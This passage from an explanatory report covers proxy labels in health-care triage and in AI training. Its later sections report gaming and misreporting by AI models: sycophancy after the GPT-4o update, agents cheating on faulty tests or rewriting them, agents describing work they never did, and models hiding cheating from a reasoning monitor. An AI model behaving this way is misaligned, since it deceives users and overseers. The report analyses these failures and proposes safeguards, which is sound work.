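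This is a useful warning sign, but it does not measure need. Two groups can be equally hard to learn even if one is much sicker. The tool can also compare only the labels a developer supplies, so it would not reveal that all of them miss patients who never see a doctor. In a separate national health survey, the tool ranked death within five years above death within one year as a label, because the five-year label showed a smaller difference between Black and white participants. But the choice of label has to start from the program's purpose, so a program meant to prevent imminent deaths should not switch to a five-year label because of that smaller difference.

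### Measuring the target in a small sample

The most direct check is to measure the target itself in a random sample of people, which is often affordable because the organization does not have to measure everyone. Suppose a hospital examines 200 Black and 200 white patients with scores near its threshold, and the number of active conditions has a standard deviation of 2 in each group. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is √(4/200 + 4/200), or 0.2 conditions. The audit found a gap of one condition at the 97th percentile, and the hospital could easily detect a gap that large with this sample. It would have to examine patients whether or not they had recent appointments, and record who refused.

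When the target is too hard to measure even in a sample, the choice of substitute determines what the check can establish. If the substitute is a consequence of the target, finding a gap is more informative than finding none, for the reasons given in the earlier discussion of calibration. Mhasawade and colleagues show that the reverse is true when the substitute is a cause of the target. Suppose the target is stroke, and group membership and the model's inputs affect strokes only through blood pressure. If Black and white patients with the same score have the same blood pressure, they also have the same risk of stroke. But if their blood pressure differs, proving that their stroke risk differs requires further assumptions. The check fails if something else, such as untreated diabetes, makes strokes more common in one group at the same blood pressure.

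### Need and benefit

Need and benefit can differ, so even a perfect measure of need may rank people badly. Suppose a program has 100 places. One hundred very frail patients each have an 80% chance of a hospital stay, which a nurse's help would lower to 78%. Another 100 moderately ill patients each have a 40% chance, which the same help would lower to 25%. Enrolling the frail patients would prevent two hospital stays, while enrolling the moderately ill would prevent 15.

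Let *Y*(0) be a person's outcome without help and *Y*(1) the outcome with it, where an outcome of 1 means a hospital stay and 0 means none. Ranking by risk uses E[*Y*(0) | *X*], which a developer can estimate from the records of people who received no help. Ranking by benefit uses E[*Y*(0) − *Y*(1) | *X*], the expected reduction in the risk of a hospital stay due to help. Estimating this requires a randomized trial or strong assumptions about why some people got help and others did not.

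### Two trials of care coordination

The Camden Coalition, a group of health care providers in New Jersey, became famous for finding patients who were repeatedly hospitalized and sending teams to help them. The federal government funded versions of its program in other cities before anyone had tested it rigorously. In *Health Care Hotspotting*, Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 800 hospitalized patients to the program or to usual care. Each patient had been hospitalized at least one other time in the previous six months and had at least two chronic conditions, along with problems such as homelessness, addiction or a lack of social support.

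Nurses, social workers and health workers visited the enrolled patients at home, went with them to appointments, managed their medications and helped them apply for benefits. The average patient received 7.6 home visits. Within 180 days, 62.3% of the enrolled patients and 61.7% of the control group were readmitted to the hospital. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted difference ranges from a decrease of 6.0 percentage points to an increase of 7.6, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a small one.

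The share of enrolled patients with a hospital admission was 38 percentage points lower in the six months after enrollment than in the six months before, but it fell just as much in the control group. A study without a control group would have wrongly credited the program with the decline. The program had selected people at an unusually bad time, and many of them were going to improve anyway. This *regression to the mean* affects any program that selects people for extreme recent spending or hospital use. The before-and-after change also depended on the period chosen for comparison. Compared with the period from 12 to 18 months before enrollment, the share of enrolled patients with an admission had risen by 29 percentage points.

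The patients clearly had great needs, so the trial is a serious reason not to treat need as a measure of benefit. It is weaker evidence that less needy patients would have gained more, because it did not enroll any. The researchers compared patients with two admissions in the previous year to those with three or more, and found no significant effect in either group. The program itself may have been part of the problem. The Coalition wanted patients to get a home visit within five days and a doctor's appointment within seven, but only 28% got both on time, partly because some patients had no phone or stable housing and doctors had few openings.

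Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023) reanalyzed the data in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* and found that greater participation was associated with lower readmission rates after 30 and 90 days. Some of the researchers worked for the Coalition. The finding is a reason to study how to keep patients involved, but it is weaker evidence than the randomized comparison because patients who take part more may differ in ways the data do not capture.

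*Care Coordination for High-Need, High-Cost Commercially Insured Patients* (Duru, Harwood and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial, with a selection rule closer to the one in the care management audit. A national insurer selected adults in the top 5% of spending whom its models predicted would stay there. The analysis covered 93,379 of them. Nurses called the patients assigned to the program, reviewed their medications and drew up a plan for their medical and social needs.

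Over the following year, the two groups had the same number of emergency visits, and their hospital admissions and costs did not differ significantly. Average monthly costs were $2,568 in the program group and $2,507 in the control group. Both groups had averaged about $3,900 a month beforehand, so in a simple before-and-after comparison the program would have appeared to cut costs by about a third.

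Only 26% of the patients assigned to the program took part, but Duru and colleagues still found no benefit when they estimated its effect on the people who took part because they were offered it. They conclude that making the program stronger matters more than getting more people to join. Their results fit the earlier research they cite, including a review in which 13 of 15 Medicare coordination programs did not reduce hospital stays.

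Neither trial compared two ways of choosing patients. A hospital that switched from a cost label to an illness label might offer a care program to sicker people without making anyone healthier, if the program does little for them. Testing this would require randomly offering the program to some of the patients each label selects, then comparing the program's effect under each label.

### Ranking people by estimated benefit

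Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, used data from five randomized trials to ask whether ranking by benefit would have done better than ranking by risk. The trials tested grants to very poor households in India, an American job training program, small kindergarten classes in Tennessee, acupuncture for chronic headaches and a licorice solution for sore throats after surgery.

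Under any rule for deciding whom to help, the average outcome equals the average without help plus the share of people helped times the average effect on those people. Two rules that help the same number of people can therefore produce different average outcomes only if the average effect on the people they help differs. Because the trials had assigned help at random, the researchers could estimate this effect for rules that nobody had used.

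In most of the trials, people at higher risk benefited more on average, but the effects varied greatly among people with the same risk. Ranking by benefit did substantially better than ranking by risk when the researchers simulated very accurate estimates of benefit. They did this by giving the model part of the outcome data in advance, which real programs can't do. With the information available in most of the trials, the estimates of individual benefit were too inaccurate to produce this improvement.

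Sharma and Wilder also tested whether ranking by benefit still works when the data are biased. They removed the people with the largest estimated benefits from the group that had received help, and those with the smallest from the group that had not. Even with fairly severe bias of this kind, ranking by benefit often beat ranking by risk, provided the estimates would have been accurate without the bias. They conclude that the main obstacle to ranking by benefit is a lack of large, detailed datasets. An agency with a few hundred past cases is therefore probably better off ranking by risk while it collects the data to find out who benefits.

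In their paper on prediction and intervention, Liu and colleagues collect evidence that the relationship between risk and benefit also differs between programs. One American program gave people claiming unemployment benefits a score from 1 to 20 based on how long they were likely to need them, and required those with high scores to attend job services. A 2003 study by Black and colleagues found that predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. In Cook County, Illinois, supervised release before trial seemed to prevent somewhat more missed court dates among higher-risk defendants, but its estimated effect differed considerably by race at the same level of risk.

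Aid programs face the same choice. They often use visible signs of poverty, such as a thatched roof, to find the most deprived households. Haushofer and colleagues (2022) contrast this with choosing the households where a cash transfer would have the greatest impact.

Ranking by benefit still leaves the problem of proxy labels, because someone has to choose which outcome the help should improve. A model trained to estimate savings would count a patient as a failure if their health improved but their spending rose, and would direct the nurse elsewhere. Staff may also ignore the recommendations. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot in which some caseworkers received a tool that recommended the job program with the largest estimated effect for each person, but they largely disregarded it.

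Accurate predictions can also do little to improve outcomes. Wisconsin's public schools use a Dropout Early Warning System to find students who are unlikely to graduate. Perdomo and colleagues (2023) found that it sorted students well by risk, but Liu and colleagues describe its estimated effect on student success as weak or null. The study was observational, so it could have missed a small benefit. Perdomo and colleagues also argue that schools could direct help about as efficiently using information about schools and districts, without scoring individual students. If a school with many likely dropouts lacks tutors and counselors, a list of at-risk students adds little to what its staff already know.

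### The case for serving the worst-off

Some people would choose the frail patients in the earlier example even though the program would then prevent fewer hospital stays. They may believe that a gain matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off, or that a public program owes help first to those in the most desperate situations. Liu and colleagues accept that there can be strong moral reasons to rank by need, but want agencies to state those reasons openly and not assume that the neediest also benefit most.

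Giving extra weight to the worst-off makes the trade-off explicit. In the example, the two uses of the program would be equally good if a policymaker valued preventing a stay for a frail patient 7.5 times as much as preventing one for a moderately ill patient. Some people would accept that ratio and others would not, but they could debate it.

Sharma and Wilder built a preference for helping people at high risk into their comparison of ranking by risk and ranking by benefit. They weighted each person's gain in proportion to *e*^(α*r*), where *r* is the person's position in the risk ranking, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. If α is about 1.4, a gain to someone at the 75th percentile of risk counts twice as much as the same gain to someone at the 25th. When the estimates of benefit were accurate, ranking by benefit was usually still better, even for a policymaker who strongly preferred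 to help people at high risk. A moral preference for the worst-off therefore does not automatically justify ranking by risk, because it may still be better to choose the people among the worst-off whom the program can help.

Estimated benefit can also reflect the limits of the program. A homeless patient without a phone may gain little from a nurse who works by telephone. A model trained on that program's results would rank these patients low, and the program would have even less reason to hire someone to visit them. Ranking by need at least keeps these patients on the list, where staff can see that the help is not working.

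### The case against deciding by prediction

Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan (2023) object to all *predictive optimization*, their term for using machine learning to predict individuals' outcomes and making decisions about them based on those predictions. They argue that it fails to meet the standards of accuracy, efficiency and fairness that its developers use to defend it.

Proxy labels are only one of their reasons. They also argue that social outcomes are hard to predict, that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision, and that the people used to train a model often differ from those it later scores. Letting people contest their scores would make the process fairer but use up much of the staff time that automation was supposed to save. Because these problems are hard to remove through redesign, they believe developers should have to show that a system is not harmful before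 anyone uses it.

An agency with more applicants than places has to choose among them. Without a predictive model, agencies usually rank people by fixed categories, according to research by Johnson and Zhang (2022) that Liu and colleagues discuss. The priority categories for American housing vouchers combine health needs with local ties and traditional ideas about who deserves help, and nobody designed them around a specific housing outcome. These rules can also be arbitrary or unfair, but they are public, and an applicant can see which category decided the case more easily than with a score built from hundreds of records.

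Prediction may also be enough when the help works for nearly everyone who would otherwise suffer the harm. A person deciding whether to carry an umbrella only has to know whether it will rain, because the umbrella will work if it does. Liu and colleagues suggest that cash payments to people about to lose their homes may be similar, and describe a Los Angeles program that uses county records to find them. The comparison holds only if the payments are very effective. It applies much less well to a care program like Camden's, because predicting a hospital stay did not mean the team could prevent it.

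Some systems that use predictions have produced good results. In a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University, an advising program that used student data raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. The trial tested the advice and data together, so it does not show how much the predictions contributed. New Jersey jailed far fewer people before trial after it introduced a risk score for judges, but it was changing its bail system at the same time. The Colorado child welfare trial is better evidence of the effect of predictions, because both groups of workers could offer the same services and only one group had access to the scores.

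The two sides partly agree. All four critics also co-wrote Liu and colleagues' paper, which recommends evaluating predictive systems by their effects on people's lives and comparing them with alternatives such as expanding the service. They mainly disagree about what to do before that evidence exists. The critics' position is more convincing for decisions that can seriously harm someone, such as detaining a defendant or investigating a parent. A bad score can do less harm when a hospital uses it to offer extra nursing, though the patients it passes over still miss that care.

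### Legal duties to check these tools

Much official guidance on medical software concentrates on the data. The US Food and Drug Administration's principles for machine learning stress that datasets should represent the software's intended patients, and the European Union's AI Act calls for testing to detect bias and includes rules on data governance. However, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* points out that the choice of outcome can introduce bias even when every group is well represented.

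The most directly relevant American rule is 45 CFR 92.210, which the Department of Health and Human Services issued in 2024 under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. Section 1557 prohibits discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. The proposed rule banned discrimination through "clinical algorithms", and the final rule used the broader term "patient care decision support tools". It covered discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. It also required health organizations, from May 2025, to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure any of these characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

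The duty to identify tools depended on their inputs, which makes it a poor way to find a biased label. A hospital searching for software that used race would not have flagged Optum's product, which did not use it. If the product used age or sex, the hospital would have had to examine it, but perhaps only for problems with those inputs. The general ban on discrimination still applied whatever the inputs, so a hospital that learned of a biased label could not safely ignore it.

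Runquist noted in 2026 that the federal government has been narrowing its requirements, so a hospital should confirm which parts of the 2024 rule are still in force before relying on it.

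## Evidence from training AI systems on proxy objectives

Prioritization software predicts a label, and staff act on the prediction. Developers of chatbots and AI agents instead use labels to score what a system produces, then adjust the system until its scores go up. (An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, for example by writing code, running it and fixing what fails.) A flaw in a training label therefore changes how the system behaves, rather than the order of a list as it would in a hospital.

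### How a reward model learns what people approve of

The developer of a language model wants it to give useful answers, but nobody has a formula for usefulness, so the developer asks people. Raters read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score *r*, and in the usual version the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

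P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead means a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as well as possible.

The reward model can then rate responses in place of the raters. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next stage, *reinforcement learning*. The language model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them using its reward signals, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely. Since no person has to read each response, the developer can repeat this a great many times.

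Human approval, recorded as a click after someone reads an answer, is a proxy label for whether the answer is correct and helps the person. A rater may not notice that a confident medical claim is false. A user may well press thumbs-up after being told that their business plan is brilliant. The best-studied consequence is *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often five reward models favored a wrong answer after a user suggested it. On a broad test of knowledge, models that had favored the right answer switched to the suggested one in 22% to 55% of cases. On math problems, the range was 25% to 87%. The researchers then tried to remove the preference for agreeing with the user from the models' internal calculations. This often reduced the switching, but one model's rate on the math problems rose from 76% to 89%.

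*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes optimizing a model against such a score through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It proves that sycophancy increases when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the highest-scoring answers the model gave before RLHF.

Flattery can increase quickly as training favors reward more strongly. Suppose a model flatters the user in 20% of its answers and is candid in the rest, and the reward model scores every flattering answer one point higher than a candid one. In a common form of training, each answer's final probability is proportional to its original probability times *e*^(*kr*), where *r* is the answer's reward and *k* is how strongly training favors reward. This multiplies the odds of flattery by *e*^*k*, so flattery rises to 40% of answers when *k* is 1, 65% when *k* is 2 and 93% when *k* is 4, even though the reward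 model's error remains one point.

### Goodhart's law and objectives that leave something out

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The target is whatever people are trying to raise, which for a trained system is the label. For example, customers who learn that the word "urgent" brings a faster reply may use it in requests that aren't urgent, which makes the word a worse measure of urgency.

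The law is a rule of thumb that doesn't specify when it applies. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) derives conditions for one kind of mistake, an objective that leaves out things people value. To illustrate, suppose a care program has 100 nurse hours a week to divide between phone calls and home visits. If *x* hours go to calls and *y* to visits, the value to patients is √*x* + √*y*, so each extra hour of either helps less than the one before. The phone system logs calls but nothing logs visits, so the manager tells a scheduling agent to maximize hours spent on calls.

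| Hours on calls | Hours on visits | Value to patients |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

At first the agent does some good, because the program had been making too few calls. A manager who reviewed the results at 50 hours would be pleased. But the agent's objective gives it no reason to stop there, so it continues until no visits are left.

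In the general model, a person values *L* attributes of the world, and more of each is always better. Limited resources make it impossible to keep increasing all of them forever. The agent's objective includes only some of the attributes, and the agent keeps improving that objective as far as it can. The first theorem is that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value.

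The lowest value may still be tolerable. In the example, the loss stops at a value of 10 because hours cannot fall below zero. The second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no such limit. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns, together with some technical conditions, are enough to ensure this. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a content recommendation system that could be judged on ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Whichever two its designers choose to optimize, the total value eventually falls below where it started.

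The theorem applies to a real system only if the agent can take resources from the omitted attributes and keeps optimizing. A developer who stops early may get only the benefit, like the manager at 50 hours. The theorem also assumes that the attributes in the objective are measured correctly, so it does not cover a label like medical spending, which does not accurately measure what it is supposed to represent.

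An objective can include everything that matters and still go wrong if it rewards a means as though it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a slight error of this kind can have severe consequences. Suppose an agent earns 100 points when a patient recovers and then waits about 50 weeks before it can help another patient recover, which averages roughly 2 points a week. If the designer also gives 5 points for each week a patient is enrolled, because enrollment usually leads to recovery, the agent earns more by keeping one patient enrolled forever.

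### Two reward signals that misled their developers

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The company says the model validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on April 25 and began withdrawing the update on April 28. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

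In its fuller account, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no measurements. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

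Before launching the update, OpenAI checked it partly against the same kind of approval it had just trained on, much as the vendor of the care management software checked predicted costs against actual costs. The company's standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. It later called the launch the wrong decision.

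*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of Meta's chat models, built between January 2024 and April 2025 mainly to make conversations more engaging. For version 12, the reward model scored the new answers above the old ones in 70.7% of comparisons on prompts from users, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but in only 43.7% on internal prompts. In a randomized test with live users, engagement among active users was 2.9% lower with the new version. The team concluded that training had pushed the model toward answers the reward model could not score reliably. It now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

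Meta caught the error because it had a measure separate from the reward model. But engagement is also a proxy if the goal is to benefit users. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimized for well-being, cites reports of conversations in which a chatbot kept affirming a user's increasingly detached account of reality. A long conversation of that kind would count as deep engagement.

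### Experiments with a known gap

In a live product, nobody has a full record of how good each answer was. An experimenter can get around this by deliberately creating a gap between label and target. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) did this with health questions in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, where reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing the intended task. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using a larger language model as the grader. In some runs, a second grader added a bonus whenever an answer contained a chosen feature unrelated to its medical quality.

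| Training | Score on a health benchmark |
|---|---|
| None | 42.8 |
| Grader without a planted bias | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 44.4 |
| Bonus for phrases of blessing | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 |

The self-praise bonus left the model worse than it had been before any training. The other two bonuses prevented most of the improvement the model would otherwise have made, but a developer who compared only the scores from before and after training would have seen a small gain and might have been satisfied.

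Across two kinds of task, the model started exploiting the bonus between steps 68 and 478 in six of the eight setups, and never did in the other two. It tended to start sooner when the feature was already correlated with good answers. This is a problem for anyone choosing a proxy, because people choose proxies that correlate with the target. The experiment cannot show how common such biases are in real graders, because the researchers introduced them.

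Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, used small grid puzzles, each with a reward the agent could observe and a hidden score for what the designer wanted. In one puzzle, the short route crosses a hazard, and the observed reward penalizes this only when a supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, took the short route whether or not a supervisor was present. It averaged 28.1 on the observed reward and 13.4 on the hidden score. When the researchers trained smaller models directly on the observed reward, the gap widened. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy early and settled on it before discovering the safe one.

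The results from the untrained models need more caution, because the prompts described neither the goal nor the safety rule. Failing to avoid a hazard is not really gaming if the prompt never mentioned the rule. When the researchers told one model the goal in a puzzle where the agent should complete laps of a track, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0. A related model that reasons at length before acting scored 48.4 without being told. Good hidden scores could also be accidental. In a puzzle about accepting shutdown, the same reasoning model scored well because it misidentified the shutdown square as something to collect.

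Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, removed most of this ambiguity by stating the rule. In 17 preregistered experiments, 20,111 agents each had to solve a programming problem that came with one faulty test, which correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, and agents could report the fault instead.

In one comparison, 30 of 68 agents working alone broke the rule after reading that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, while 4 of 68 agents working in teams broke it without reading this. Once agents could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of them cheated. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat, nearly always labeled as rejected, still cheated. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, was the exception, reporting the faulty test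 in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

The agents in these experiments were already trained and received no further training, so the results concern how they respond to a stated measure of success. The results come from a single kind of task, but they show that two agents can behave quite differently when given the same flawed measure.

### Automatic checks as a convenient label

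Human raters are slow and easy to please, so developers increasingly train on tasks that a computer can check, such as math problems with known answers or code with tests. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) dates the wide adoption of this method to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Like insurance claims, these labels are attractive because they already exist or cost almost nothing to produce, and because nobody has to argue about them.

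The quality of a label depends on how much of the target the check covers. When the goal is to prove a stated theorem and a program verifies every step, the check covers nearly everything, but software tests cover less. *SWE-Gate* (2026) gave four models real software bugs to fix, then ran a second set of checks for requirements that the ordinary tests had left out. Of the 644 fixes that passed the ordinary tests, 221 (34.3%) failed the second set.

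Some goals cannot be checked automatically. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think most tests of whether AI can automate AI research measure performance on verifiable tasks.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in model credits and additional computing power. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. The agents did all of the engineering without help, but the reviewers clearly rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

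The agents regularly sent drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems that human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. They finished with more than half of their model credits unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and some of the researchers are known for doubting forecasts of explosive AI progress. A repeat of one project with a different company's model and software produced similar failures. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since replaced, so the size of the gap could have changed.

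Two larger or newer tests support the same conclusion. Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents write 135 follow-up papers on problems supplied by scientists at American national laboratories. None met all of the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the paper described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records. The agents had produced papers that looked finished, and appearance is what a hurried reader would check. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a new training technique comparable to one that people had recently published. The best attempts achieved 15% of the published technique's gains.

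None of these studies tests whether the choice of training label caused the gap. It is plausible that models are weak at open-ended work because developers rewarded what they could check, but open-ended research might be harder however a developer trains for it. Owen and Bye's result also complicates the first explanation, because the agents struggled to invent a training technique even though the gains from one are easy to measure. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay accompanying the study of the two papers, predicts only that near-term progress will be fast wherever success can be verified.

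The choice of label also affects what outsiders believe about AI. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Hall, Hooker and colleagues argue that benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to specify, grade and optimize for. They add that benchmarks can overstate what AI does in practice but can also understate it, partly because they allow only small budgets and little time.

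### What carries over from triage

The closest parallel with triage systems is that checking a system against the measure it learned from doesn't reveal the error. The care management software predicted costs accurately while ranking Black patients below equally ill white patients. *FeatureArc* (2026) found a similar problem with coding agents that wrote their own tests. When an agent finished with its own tests passing, its work passed a hidden set of tests 52.7% of the time, barely above the overall rate of 50.4%. An agent that misunderstands a requirement will probably repeat the misunderstanding in its tests.

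The parallel is weaker for how the error grows. Ranking patients by spending does not lower their spending, at least not quickly, and the software does not search for patients whose bills are misleading. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, tries many responses and strengthens those that score well, including those that score well because the label is wrong. A small bias that would barely affect a ranking can therefore come to dominate a trained system's behavior.

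An agent can also change the thing being measured. The risk scores in hospitals and child welfare agencies affected later records only through what staff did with them. A coding agent, however, may have access to the files that test its work, and Vaid notes that agents have rewritten them. Vaid also cites research in which cheating learned on some training tasks spread to unrelated ones. By contrast, overrating the need of people with large bills does not lead a hospital model to falsify their charts.

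The other difference is more hopeful. A manager could not have explained the hospital's real purpose to the care management software, which had no way of representing it. A language model can often work out what its user wants, and it can take instructions about it. Stating the goal helped in the lap puzzle. In Vaid's experiments, adding a note that the test was faulty cut copying of an accepted cheat from 86% to 44% in one model and from 95% to 81% in another.

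Understanding the goal is clearly not enough to prevent cheating, because the agents that cheated had all received the rule against it. But developers can train a system that understands the goal to report when a measure is bad, which the hospital's software could not have learned from any amount of claims data. Claude Opus 5.5's record in Vaid's experiments suggests that this is achievable for at least one sort of task.

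### Practices for setting objectives

The audits suggest habits that AI developers could adopt with little extra work. The first is to write down the target before choosing a label, in words that do not mention the label. The hospital manager who thought the software predicted "risk" had skipped this step. For a chatbot, the target could be "users end up with correct information and sound decisions" but not "users rate it highly," which only restates the label. It also helps to list what the label omits, because under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, an agent with limited resources will sacrifice those things. A manager who had listed "home visits" would have known to monitor them.

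Developers should then test the system against an outcome they did not use to train it. Obermeyer and colleagues compared cost scores with illness, and the Colorado trial compared child welfare decisions with hospital records that the agency did not control. For AI systems, the equivalent may be a second set of tests, as in *SWE-Gate*, or review by subject experts. A bad result also needs to be able to stop a release. OpenAI knew of its testers' doubts and launched anyway, but it has since committed to blocking launches over behavior problems even when its metrics look good.

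The independent measure has to stay out of the reward, or it becomes another proxy. Developers will want to add it as soon as it finds a problem. In a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, which Vaid summarizes, a monitor could detect cheating by reading a model's written reasoning. After the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, models under strong optimization kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid it. A developer can use such a check to decide whether to fix the training process, while keeping at least one check that the system never trains on.

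The cases a label ranks low also deserve review. The ECG models did worse than chance on untested patients, and Allegheny's housing tool can give a low score to someone whose file is nearly empty. Developers tend to read a system's best-scoring outputs or complaints about it. In Vaid's setup, an agent that wrote correct code and reported the fault would have failed the test and been rejected. Training on that test would have taught agents to stop reporting. Having people read a random sample of low-scoring outputs each week, without seeing the scores, would reveal such cases.

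Finally, the label should be open to revision. Allegheny County dropped its re-referral model after finding that the model did not improve predictions of children's injuries. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show why revision can work even when no single objective is complete. In the nursing example, an extra hour of calls is initially worth about twice as much as an extra hour of visits, so rewarding calls makes sense at first. Once calls and visits each reach 50 hours, an extra hour of either is worth the same, and the manager should change the objective or stop the agent.

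They prove that repeated updates of this kind can keep improving outcomes if the agent does not waste resources and does not change the world faster than people can respond. If the agent might waste resources without limit, the only safe choice in their model is to switch it off at once. The method also depends on the agent letting people change its objective. A developer can test this by revising the objective partway through a task and checking whether the agent follows the new one.
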